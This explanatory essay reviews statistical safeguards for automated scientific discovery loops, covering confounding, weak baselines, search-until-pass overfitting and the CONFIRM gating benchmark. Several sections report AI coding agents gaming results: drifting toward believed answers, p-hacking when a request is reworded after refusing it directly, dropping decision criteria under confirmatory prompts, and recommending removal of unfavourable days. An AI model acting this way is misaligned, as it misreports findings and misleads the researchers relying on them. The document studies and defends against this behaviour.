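Suppose a loop compares the volume of a brain region in 500 patients with depression and 500 healthy people, and depression has no effect on the volume. Site A scanned 80% of the patients and 20% of the healthy people, and site B scanned the rest. Site A's scanner adds 0.5 standard deviations to every measurement. That raises the patients' average by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the healthy average by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations.

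This finding will pass a permutation test that shuffles the diagnosis labels freely. After the shuffle, about half of each relabelled group comes from site A, so the scanner adds about 0.25 to both averages and its effect cancels out in the difference. The shuffled differences cluster around zero, and the largest of 9,999 will typically be about 0.25. The real difference of 0.3 is larger than all of them, so p = 1/10,000. The test correctly shows that diagnosis and measured volume are related in these data.

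The finding is also stable. The difference will be significant at 0.05 in about 97% of random halves of the data, which exceeds even a stability threshold of 0.9. The difference would also appear in new participants from the same two sites.

Shuffling labels within each site fixes the problem. The test reassigns labels only among the 500 people at site A (400 patients and 100 healthy people), and does the same separately at site B. Every shuffled dataset still has 400 "patients" at site A, so the scanner adds 0.3 to the shuffled differences too. The real difference falls in the middle of the shuffled ones, and p is about 0.5.

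*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. Its null hypothesis is that diagnosis and volume are unrelated among people at the same site, which is closer to what the loop must rule out to support its claim. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the same kind of restricted shuffling for brain imaging.

The correction reduces the power to detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the 0.05 level from 89% to 72%. Because patients and healthy people are split so unevenly between the sites, the 1,000 participants provide only as much information as 640 would in a balanced study. If site A had scanned all of the patients and none of the healthy people, shuffling labels within each site would change nothing, and p would always be 1. This would be correct, because the effect of the disease would be indistinguishable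 from the effect of the scanner.

Age is harder to handle than site because few people share an exact age. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to shuffle the variable under test that favours rearrangements preserving its link to the confounders. This requires a model of that link, and the proven limit on false positives loosens as the model gets worse.

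All of these methods need a record of the confound. CONFIRM's confound gate, for example, checks site, scanner, magnetic field strength and processing software version. When Wei and colleagues removed only that gate, the system accepted 36 of 150 deliberately flawed claims (24%), compared with none before. Only 42 of the 150 were site-confounded, so the gates for power, stability, replication and multiple testing had caught few of those.

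### Weak baselines

Many automated systems report that a new model is better than an old one, called the baseline. A weak baseline makes any new model look good. Suppose a new model classifies 85% of 1,000 held-out cases correctly, and the standard method would do the same if it were tuned. The system compares the new model with an untuned version that gets 78%. A paired permutation test will give a p-value below 0.001. The new model does beat the untuned version, but the report will wrongly imply that it is an advance on the standard method.

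Weak baselines are common in human research. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Of 76 such papers, 60 (79%) had compared against a weak baseline. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed reported at least one baseline result significantly worse than a value already published for the same method. A paper is counted even if only one of its many baseline results is poor, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of the papers' conclusions are wrong.

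Some studies omit even the most basic comparison, which is with random guessing. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) re-examined one such study's models for predicting whether people want a room warmer, cooler or unchanged. All of them did worse than random guessing on a score that gives each answer equal weight.

A loop can build its own baselines. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading journals that had introduced deep-learning methods. They gave each task to Claude Opus 5, with no pretrained models and a 30-minute limit on running its program. They scored the result as

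baseline strength = (baseline − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor),

where a trivial predictor always gives the same answer or follows a fixed rule. If the trivial predictor scores 50%, the published model 90% and the new baseline 88%, the strength is 38/40, or 0.95. The median across the 36 tasks was 0.955, and on 12 of them the automatic baseline matched or beat the published model.

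Some of these baselines were not very simple, since 47 of the 157 working programs used a neural-network library. The task instructions usually stated the published score, which gave the model a target. On six tasks, the baseline recovered less than half of the gain. Even so, this check takes little effort. It works best if the agent that builds the baseline isn't judged on the new model's success, because a loop that writes both can make its discovery look better by putting little effort into the baseline.

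### Whether existing data can settle a claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that better analysis alone cannot solve these problems. A coding agent can run its program and see wrong versions fail, but an agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no such external check. Changing the exclusions, the adjustments or the model only adds another plausible account of the same observations. Observational data also cannot test the assumptions needed to read a correlation as a cause. The paper concludes that without an experiment, an agent's findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses.

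As an illustration, the researchers gave two agents the same NHANES health-survey data and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression. It found that depression scores, which can reach 27, were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The other had to show no relation, and it reported p = 0.855.

This demonstration is weaker than it looks. The prompts required the first agent to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, smoking and other factors, while the second had to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex. The results also do not really conflict. The second agent reported its estimate per 1 nmol/L, and when converted to the first agent's units, its 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise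 to detect such a small relation.

Other studies support the general argument better than that example does. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate artificial systems whose causes the researchers knew. Using only observations of six-variable systems, GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the tasks. But its maps of what caused what scored only 0.471 out of 1, so an agent can evidently predict well with the wrong causal picture.

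Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, show how an intervention can overturn a convincing explanation. They compared programs that design RNA molecules to fold into a required shape, and asked why an independent folding predictor confirmed more designs from some programs than from others. The better programs' designs contained fewer "decoys", stretches that could pair with the wrong part of the molecule. Among the weaker program's designs, those with fewer decoys were also more likely to be confirmed, even after adjustment for chemical composition. But when the researchers changed the weaker program to produce fewer decoys, its confirmation rate did not rise (9.0%, compared with 10.8% before). They report four cases in which a plausible explanation with statistical support turned out to be wrong. The work was done entirely on a computer, so an adversarial experiment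 does not always need a laboratory.

A simulation can serve the same purpose. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a detector. In 7 of 28 runs, the agents got a result that looked right but defended it with false physics. In three of those runs, the agents measured the share of each event's light that arrived early. This separated the particles well at 10 metres, and the agents claimed that electrons produce a sharper first flash. At 25 metres the separation vanished, and a direct measurement at 10 metres showed that muons have the sharper flash. Eulig proposes testing each claim just outside the conditions that produced it, which catches explanations that the agent has overgeneralized.

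Better gates can catch many errors without new data. The preservation test rejected every empty model, within-site shuffling removes the scanner effect, and comparison with a stronger baseline exposes a false advance. A gate can also save a sound claim from a flawed analysis. CONFIRM withheld the claim that the brain's fluid-filled ventricles are larger in older people, because the processing software version varied with age and the analysis had left it out. An LLM added the software version to the plan, and the revised claim held up on data that the search had not used.

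*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points to the do-calculus, a set of formal rules for determining whether a causal effect can be worked out from a given mix of observations and experiments. In the two-site study, observations are enough if site is the only confound, because we can adjust for it. But that assumption has to come from outside the data.

Experiments do not replace gates either. The coding agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested found significant effects in simulated randomised trials of a programme that had no effect, because randomisation does not stop anyone from choosing among outcomes, although it removes confounding. Yang and colleagues found that even strong agents struggled when they had to rely on interventions alone, and often stopped too early. Some experiments are also too expensive or unethical to run. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific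 Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that past data establish correlations, not causes, but recommends using them to discard weak hypotheses before paying for an experiment.

The adversarial argument is therefore right about which findings can be called verified, but it gives no reason to skip the gates. A well-designed loop would use the gates to choose which candidates to test by experiment, then use the experiment to test the rival explanation that the existing data cannot exclude. In the two-site study, that could mean scanning twenty volunteers on both machines.

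## Searching until a test is passed

If a discovery loop revises an analysis after each failed test and stops when one passes, it selects analyses for their ability to pass. An analysis may pass because it is better or because it fits chance features of the dataset, and the test result alone can't show which. The loop can therefore accept a false result without anyone intending it.

### Drift without intent

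Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded the process round by round. They gave Claude Code agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, with a dataset for each. A system prompt gave each agent a belief about the answer and told it to analyse the data rigorously. No prompt asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models to report.

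In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them widened over later rounds, and widened again when the agents chose what to report. For example, two agents working on the immigration data both found small negative associations in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded them in its notes as a consistent pattern. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them, and planned to adjust for those differences next. Either response is defensible, but an agent that questions only the results that contradict its beliefs will end up with results that support them.

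The final gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views on immigration. When the researchers shuffled the immigration data so that no relation could exist, a smaller gap remained. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and most of the human reviewers agreed on 31 of a sample of 40. All the reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, roughly what a published paper would contain, with nothing about the other 99 models.

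*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs that, unlike those agents, were given no belief favouring one direction. Eleven LLMs each analysed 240 simulated experiments in which treatment was randomly assigned and had no effect. They had ten rounds to choose which background variables to adjust for, and saw the estimate and p-value each time. In their final reports, the models claimed a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments. If they had reported their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, the rate would have been 7.5%.

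The paper calls this a doubling, which is correct compared with the nominal 5%, but the search raised the rate by about half compared with the first analyses. The increase is modest because random assignment keeps the estimate nearly the same whichever variables the agent adjusts for, so the agent has little to select from. The coding agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested could also choose which outcome to analyze, and they reported false effects far more often.

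### The best of 1,000 noise candidates

Even a search that learns nothing from its failures will produce an impressive winner if it is long enough. A z-score is the number of standard errors by which a result differs from zero. If every candidate is independent noise, the expected z-score of the best one depends only on how many there are:

| Noise candidates | Expected z-score of the best | One-sided p-value for that z-score alone |
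|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.00006 |

The z-score rises slowly, but each tenfold increase in the search makes the winner's p-value about ten times smaller.

Finance has a standard correction for this, because investment firms routinely test thousands of trading rules on the same price history. They rank the rules by Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). They first approximate the expected best z-score of N noise candidates as

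(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For N = 1,000 this gives 3.26, close to the exact 3.24. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the rules gives SR₀, the ratio that the luckiest worthless rule would be expected to show. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + (g₄ − 1)·SR²/4) ),

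where SR is the winner's ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and g₃ and g₄ measure how lopsided and how prone to extremes the returns are. The result is a probability, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

Suppose a loop tests 1,000 rules on five years of daily returns and reports the best one, which has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. The standard error of that ratio over five years is about 0.45, so the ratio is 3.4 standard errors above zero, with p = 0.0004. But the best of 1,000 worthless rules would be expected to have a ratio of about 1.45. The deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.54, so the rule fails.

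To pass, the winning rule would need an annual ratio of about 2.2, or 4.9 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction would require 3.9 standard errors. The deflated ratio is stricter because the winner must beat the expected best by a clear margin, and the best of 1,000 independent noise rules would do so in only about one search in 2,000. A threshold this strict will also reject many real but modest effects.

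The correction also needs a full log of attempts, because N has to include every rule the loop tried and dropped. Near-duplicates should count for less than independent ideas, which requires a further estimate. The program that runs the analyses has to keep the log, because an agent's own count varies with the data, as the restaurant study showed. CONFIRM's penalty for follow-up searches depends on the same kind of record.

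If nobody logged a search, one can still estimate afterwards what it could have found. Miao and colleagues define an m-value as the probability that a randomly drawn acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the question many times and logging every model. For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed review, and the middle 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. One human team had reported a z-score of −12.2, which had an m-value of 0.03.

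The set of analyses cost about $100, far less than replaying an agent to correct its p-value, and it can be reused for every claim about that question. But the m-value measures how unusual an analysis is, and an unusual analysis may be the only one that removes a confound. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents generate.

### Using up held-out data

The statistician David Freedman showed in 1983 that reusing data just once can produce a false finding. He generated 100 observations of a random outcome and 50 random predictors. A regression on all 50 predictors was not significant, with an overall p-value of 0.53. He then kept the 15 predictors with individual p-values below 0.25 and fitted the regression again to the same data. The overall p-value fell to 0.0005, and six of the 15 predictors were significant at 0.05. Statisticians call this effect Freedman's paradox.

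Holding data back prevents overfitting only if the search gets no feedback from those data. Even one bit of feedback per attempt adds up. Suppose a search submits 200 sets of random guesses for 1,000 held-out yes-or-no cases, and the only feedback is whether each set scored above or below half. The search reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets, then takes a majority vote across all 200. Each set is now right on about 51.3% of the held-out cases, and the vote is right on about 64%, though it would be right only half the time on new cases. A search combines lucky guesses in much the same way when it keeps every change that raises its held-out score.

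Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, designed a procedure that limits what the search can learn:

1. Set a tolerance, such as four percentage points, add a little random noise to it, and fix a budget of corrections.
2. Score each new candidate on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two scores agree to within the tolerance, allowing for some fresh noise, return the training score. The search then learns almost nothing about the held-out cases.
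4. If they disagree by more, return the held-out score with noise added. Draw new noise for the tolerance and deduct one from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member. If the answers reveal almost nothing about individual held-out cases, the search cannot fit itself to them. The procedure can answer very many questions because only those that expose overfitting use up its budget.

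The team's demonstration used 10,000 random variables to predict random labels, with 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 held out. The search picked the 500 variables that looked best on both sets. An ordinary held-out test then gave an accuracy of 63%, while the reusable one gave about 50%, the correct figure for random labels.

Both the tolerance and the noise need plenty of data. With 10,000 held-out cases, the standard error of an accuracy score is half a percentage point, so a four-point tolerance is generous. With 200 cases, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the tolerance would have to be much wider, and a search could overfit substantially before the procedure detected it.

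The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) devised for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It stores the best held-out score so far. If a new candidate beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. In the guessing example, with a current best of 50% and a step of five points, a sheet must score above 55% to change the reported score. In roughly 85% of such searches, none of the 200 sheets would score that high, and the loop would have nothing to combine.

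The drawback is that small real improvements get no credit, even when several together would matter. The guarantee also covers only the best score, and its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error takes eight times the data, compared with four times for a single test on untouched data.

The remaining remedy is fresh data. When an LLM produces the data, researchers can get fresh data by preregistering the study for a future model. For randomised experiments, He and colleagues propose a rule called Lock Before Reveal, which splits an experiment into batches. The system fixes its analysis of a batch before seeing the outcomes, records the result permanently, and only then uses those outcomes to improve the analysis of the next batch. The false-positive rate was 6.8%, about the same as with no search. When the researchers ran all the adjustments that the models had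 proposed under this rule on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate went back up to between 9% and 12%, so the protection came from fixing each analysis before seeing the outcomes and not from better proposals.

Reserving fresh data for the estimate usually reduces precision. Searching on three of the ten batches and estimating the effect from the other seven gave confidence intervals 2% to 7% wider than no adjustment. Lock Before Reveal uses every batch for the estimate, and a version that accumulates useful adjustments gave intervals 13% to 17% narrower. But the method works only if the question stays fixed, because a loop that picked a new outcome after each batch would be averaging estimates of different effects. It also requires known randomisation probabilities, which rules out most existing datasets.

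### Why competitions show so little overfitting

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, but seem to have overfitted to them only slightly. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Organisers score entries repeatedly on one part of the test data, then use a hidden part for the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted to the first part, their scores should have dropped on the hidden part. In most competitions the two scores were close.

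In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test corresponded to larger improvements on the new one. If years of reuse had led to overfitting, the improvements would have been smaller on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

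This is good evidence that reuse does less harm than the worst case allows, and the same should hold for agents doing this kind of work. When an agent is improving a classifier using a fixed score and tens of thousands of test cases, real differences between models will usually be much larger than any gain from luck.

The Kaggle result carries over poorly to a loop that looks for effects in a cohort of a few hundred patients. Competition organisers fix the outcome, the cases and the score, so an entrant can change only the model, but a discovery agent can often change all of these. Most of the agent's candidates may also be null, in which case those that pass do so by chance. The agent studies fit this explanation. The false-positive rate rose modestly when agents could change only the adjustment, and approached 100% for some agents that could choose their own outcome. No study has yet repeated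 the Kaggle comparison with agents making thousands of submissions, so the effect of that many attempts is still unknown.

### Rewording the request

People also ask agents for significant results. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions in which the two coding agents analysed data from four published political-science papers. The published effects were zero or close to it, so a large estimate would suggest p-hacking. The researchers varied the framing of the research question and applied four levels of pressure for a significant result.

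*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a study in which two agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for statistically significant results as scientific misconduct. When the researchers instead asked them to explore alternative models as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents began searching systematically through specifications, and their estimates grew. The inflation was greatest where the study design left the most choices open.

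The refusals therefore depended on how the request was worded, since the work requested was much the same. Blocking the reworded prompt would be a poor remedy, because an honest multiverse analysis also explores alternative models. The honest analysis differs in reporting the full range of results rather than only one end of it. A program that runs the models and prints all the estimates keeps the agent from choosing which results to report, but it makes the report longer and less decisive.

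Balani and Panda tested how a model responds to pressure when it cannot search for a better result. They gave it fixed tables of results, with instructions that ranged from neutral to one-sided, and had another LLM judge 480 responses. Only five made a result sound better than it was. When told to build the strongest positive case from a small, inconclusive study, the model wrongly treated the study as good evidence of no effect in all 30 responses. So pressure to find something did much less harm when the model could not run new analyses.

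The opposite instruction was more damaging. The model wrongly cast doubt on a clear, real effect in 29 of 30 responses when told to be brutally critical of it. A loop that uses a harsh critic to offset an eager analyst can therefore lose real findings. The prompt told the model to look only for weaknesses, so a more balanced critic might do better.

Naming a threshold in the prompt is an easy remedy with a similar drawback. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had four agents examine 700 months of returns and judge whether any of eight candidates could predict them. When none could, all four agents reported finding a predictor more often than a conventional test did. Adding a sentence that specified a 5% significance level reduced false positives for the three commercial agents, but they also detected fewer real predictors. At matched false-positive rates,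 none of the agents clearly beat the conventional test, which suggests that their apparent skill at finding signals came largely from accepting weaker evidence.

### A verdict that changes without the estimates

An agent can also change the conclusion while barely changing the numbers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces support for social policies, using data that many human teams had already analysed. Each agent made 20 runs with a neutral prompt and 20 with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to try defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

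| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly negative, as predicted | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code rarely relaxed a stated criterion and more often worked without one. Ten of its 20 conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted a decision rule from the plan, compared with two under the confirmatory prompt. Twelve of the confirmatory plans contained no criterion for a verdict, and at least ten of those runs found support. One run introduced a new rule after seeing the results, on the grounds that 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction. Codex moved towards rules that gave it two chances to find support, such as requiring only one of two immigration measures to be significant.

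The claim that the estimates barely moved needs qualifying. The percentages cover every model in a run, so an agent could pick a more favourable headline estimate from the same spread without changing the percentages. Codex's share of significantly positive estimates also fell, from 15.8% to 5.0%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the prompt did not steer its choice of models, but steering would reduce contrary results like these. With 20 runs per group, the fall may also be due to chance.

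The same distinction may explain why Alizadeh and colleagues' results conflict with those of Miao and colleagues. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents only an anti-immigration belief, the average estimate hardly changed. They averaged over all the models in a run and compared these agents with neutral ones. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs after ten rounds of feedback and looked at the one model each agent chose to report.

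Researchers can keep the verdict from drifting by computing it outside the agent. If code had applied a fixed rule to a fixed primary estimate, the confirmatory prompt could not have changed the conclusion without changing that estimate. This requires the researcher to commit to one primary analysis before seeing the data, and the rule applies even if that analysis turns out to be bad. The protection is much weaker if the agent chooses which estimate the code reads.

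### Dropping the unfavourable days

The same behaviour occurs in companies' A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff retrieve and diagnose such tests. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended ways to reach significance, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. Some staff asked for this outright. One asked whether any seven-day period was significant. Another had found that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for a valid reason to do so.

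A 28-day test contains four separate weeks. If the new version has no effect, the chance that at least one week is significant at 0.05 is about 19%, and testing every overlapping seven-day window raises it further. Each of these checks once took an analyst's time, but the agent can do one in seconds.

Fixed code computes every number in the reports from Meta's agent, a safeguard that many research systems lack. This prevents invented figures, but it cannot prevent this failure, because the result for the best seven days is calculated correctly. The problem is that the design lets the agent and its user choose the days.

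The company now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the fact, and tests extended after someone saw the results. Users may still look anywhere when debugging, but product launch decisions are supposed to rest on the metrics, criteria and duration fixed before the test began. Daley and colleagues do not report how common the behaviour was or whether the audits, which take place after the user has seen the favourable number, have reduced it.

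A stricter system could refuse to compute a launch result with any date missing unless the platform had already excluded that date for everyone. Meta's tools skip platform-excluded dates automatically, so this rule would be a small extension. It would delay some legitimate corrections, such as removing a day when logging failed, until someone with no stake in the test approved them.

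## Whether automated validation reduces false discoveries

A study can show that a gate reduces false discoveries only by testing cases whose truth is known, both with and without the gate. Several studies did this with artificial cases. In Sargsyan's simulation, LORD cut the share of false findings from 41% to 1.1%. POPPER's relevance check cut false positives on one set of shuffled gene data from 34% to 8%. The preservation test in the null-controls study cut the acceptance of empty or misleading models from 65% to zero.

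Real data are harder to use because nobody knows for certain which claims are true. Wei and colleagues therefore built flawed claims from real brain scans and mixed them with published claims. They used the resulting collection, NeuroClaimBench, to test CONFIRM.

### How CONFIRM reaches a verdict

An LLM turns a research question into a machine-readable plan. The plan names the effect and its expected direction, the discovery and replication cohorts, the variables to adjust for, the number of tests, and the pass marks. The system hashes and locks the plan before it reads any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five gates:

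| Gate | A claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | Its p-value is at most 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and a record shows how the agent chose the claim |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for every recorded site, scanner, field-strength or software variable that is associated with the predictor |
| Power | The planned sample has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations |
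| Analytic stability | At least 60% of 24 alternative analyses agree |
| Independent replication | Each replication cohort, tested separately, shows a significant effect (p < 0.05) in the predicted direction |

These rules apply to claims about a single measurement. Claims about patterns across the whole brain use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and measures of how well the patterns in two cohorts overlap.

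CONFIRM sets the number of tests to the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests logged in the agent's history, and the features that the code actually fitted. If the plan declares one test, the log contains 40 and the code fitted 12 features, the p-value must be at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The agent therefore gains nothing by declaring too few tests. The rule can still undercount. If none of the 12 fitted features were among the 40 logged tests, the true total is 52.

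The power gate is demanding, because two equal groups need about 175 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 0.05 level. A plan can replace this default effect size with one from the literature, but none of the benchmark claims had an established one, so all of them used the default.

The 24 alternative analyses are the possible combinations of including or omitting head size, including or omitting site, three ways of treating outliers, and two kinds of regression. An alternative counts as agreement only if its result is in the predicted direction and passes the same corrected threshold as the main analysis. One that crashes counts as a disagreement.

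Researchers choose one of three reporting standards before they see the results. The Screen standard requires only the multiplicity and confound gates, and suits exploratory work. Replicate adds the replication gate. Full requires all five gates, and researchers can label a claim "confirmed" only under Full.

### The benchmark

NeuroClaimBench contains 489 claims that code can test on available scans. Of these, 279 are scientific claims, 60 test whether findings carry over to other collections of scans, and 150 are negative controls. Each control follows an ordinary study design with one deliberate flaw:

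| Flaw | Controls | How the researchers created it |
|---|---|---|
| Site confounding | 42 | Drew the two groups from different sites in unequal proportions |
| Broad search | 42 | Ran many tests and reported a significant one without correction |
| Random labels | 42 | Shuffled the diagnoses |
| Low power | 21 | Cut the sample severely |
| No replication | 3 | Used an effect that failed in the second cohort |

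To give the scientific claims reference labels, two LLMs assessed a fixed set of published evidence for each claim, a third arbitrated, and neuroimaging experts reviewed and finalised the labels. Most claims got no label because nobody had published direct evidence on that exact comparison. Of the 70 scientific claims used in the main results, the literature supports 51 and does not support 19. These labels record what has been published, so a false effect that many papers report would count as supported.

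### Results against the alternatives

Wei and colleagues compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report. One was the fixed rule from VERITAS. Another was a panel of three LLM critics with prompts from NeuroClaw, an existing brain-imaging agent. They also tried a single LLM judge and a simple filter that accepts any claim with p < 0.05 in the predicted direction in every cohort. All of the methods received the same evidence. The comparison covers the 46 labelled claims about single measurements and all 150 controls:

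| Method | Negative controls accepted (of 150) | Supported claims accepted (of 31) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Single LLM judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of LLM critics | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM-Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM-Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

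The language models did worst on site confounding. The panel accepted 33 of the 42 site-confounded controls and the single judge accepted at least 41, although both were given the association between site and diagnosis, which was the information they needed to reject these claims. The VERITAS rule and the significance filter also accepted nearly all of these controls, because neither checks for confounds.

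CONFIRM's advantage over the significance filter is narrower than its results on the controls suggest, because nearly all of it in this benchmark comes from checking for confounds. The filter, which requires significance in two cohorts, accepted 41 site-confounded controls but only one of the 108 controls with other flaws. On the literature claims, the two methods performed almost equally. The filter accepted 16 supported claims and CONFIRM-Full accepted 15, and each accepted two unsupported claims.

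The comparison favours CONFIRM somewhat more when whole-brain claims are included. CONFIRM-Full and the single judge then each accepted 41% of the supported claims, but CONFIRM-Full accepted two of the 19 unsupported claims and the judge accepted four.

### Removing one gate at a time

The researchers also removed each gate from CONFIRM-Full and counted the additional claims that got through:

| Gate removed | Extra supported claims (of 51) | Extra unsupported claims (of 19) | Extra controls (of 150) |
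|---|---|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured confounds | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| Power | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Analytic stability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent replication | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The confound gate accounts for most of the rejections among the controls, while the replication gate matters most for the literature claims. Without the replication gate, CONFIRM-Full would have accepted seven of the 19 unsupported claims instead of two. However, the gate also caused it to reject four supported claims.

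The zeros for multiplicity and stability reflect overlap between the two gates, so they don't show that either gate is useless. An alternative analysis counts as agreeing only if it passes the corrected threshold, so a claim that fails the multiplicity gate will usually fail the stability gate too. Among the supported claims that CONFIRM-Full withheld, 73% failed each of these gates. When the researchers removed one gate, the other still blocked the same claims. An experiment that removed both would show what they contribute together.

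### Why zero accepted controls is weak evidence

The controls break the same rules that the gates enforce, so a gate that rejects any analysis omitting a site imbalance will always reject a control that omits one. The result shows that the code works as designed, but it does not estimate how often CONFIRM would report a false claim in ordinary use. For example, no control contains an unmeasured confound or an outcome that measures the wrong thing.

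Also, only three controls test non-replication, and a gate that wrongly accepted half of such claims would still reject all three about one time in eight. The 42 random-label controls are better evidence, because shuffling the diagnoses removes any real effect and isn't tailored to one gate. CONFIRM-Full accepted none of them, so its error rate on such claims is below about 7%, with 95% confidence.

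The 19 claims unsupported by the literature are an even fairer test, because nobody designed them to fail. CONFIRM-Full accepted two of them (11%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 33%. The two accepted claims might also be true, because a lack of published support does not make a claim false. CONFIRM-Full accepted none of the three unsupported claims whose labels had the strongest agreement.

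### What the strict standard costs

CONFIRM-Full withheld 30 of the 51 literature-supported claims (59%), and 26 of those 30 failed to replicate in the second cohort. Wei and colleagues conclude that the published effects do not hold in these datasets when the analysis is fixed in advance.

That may be right, since published effects are often exaggerated. But a real effect can also fail to replicate when the second cohort is too small to detect it. The reported figures do not separate false effects from real ones that the second cohort missed.

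Relaxing the thresholds would not recover many of these claims. Varying the required agreement between analyses from 50% to 80%, or the minimum power from 70% to 90%, left the share of supported claims accepted at 41%. The effect size in the power gate can matter more, since requiring enough power to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations reduced the share to 14%.

A separate experiment avoids both the designed controls and the literature labels. CONFIRM ran on its own, using 41 questions from the literature and 250 that GPT-5.5 had proposed. These became 289 plans, of which it confirmed 74 and withheld 215. The researchers then reran the gates on groups of people that had played no part in those verdicts. They could test 65 of the confirmed claims and 144 of the withheld ones:

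| Result on held-out data | Confirmed at first | Withheld at first |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all five gates | 16 of 65 (25%) | 5 of 144 (3%) |
| Passed the replication gate | 41 of 65 (63%) | 22 of 144 (15%) |
| Failed the power gate | 39 | 72 |
| Failed the multiplicity gate | 6 | 124 |

Low power explains much of why the share is only 25%. Twenty-two of the confirmed claims passed every gate except power, and that failure reflects the size of the held-out samples more than the claims themselves. Counting those 22 as successes raises the share to 58%.

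The 24 confirmed claims that failed the replication gate are more worrying. Some are probably real effects that missed significance by chance, and some are probably false, so "confirmed" does not mean nearly certain. The gates also withheld 22 claims that did replicate, and some of those are likely to be real.

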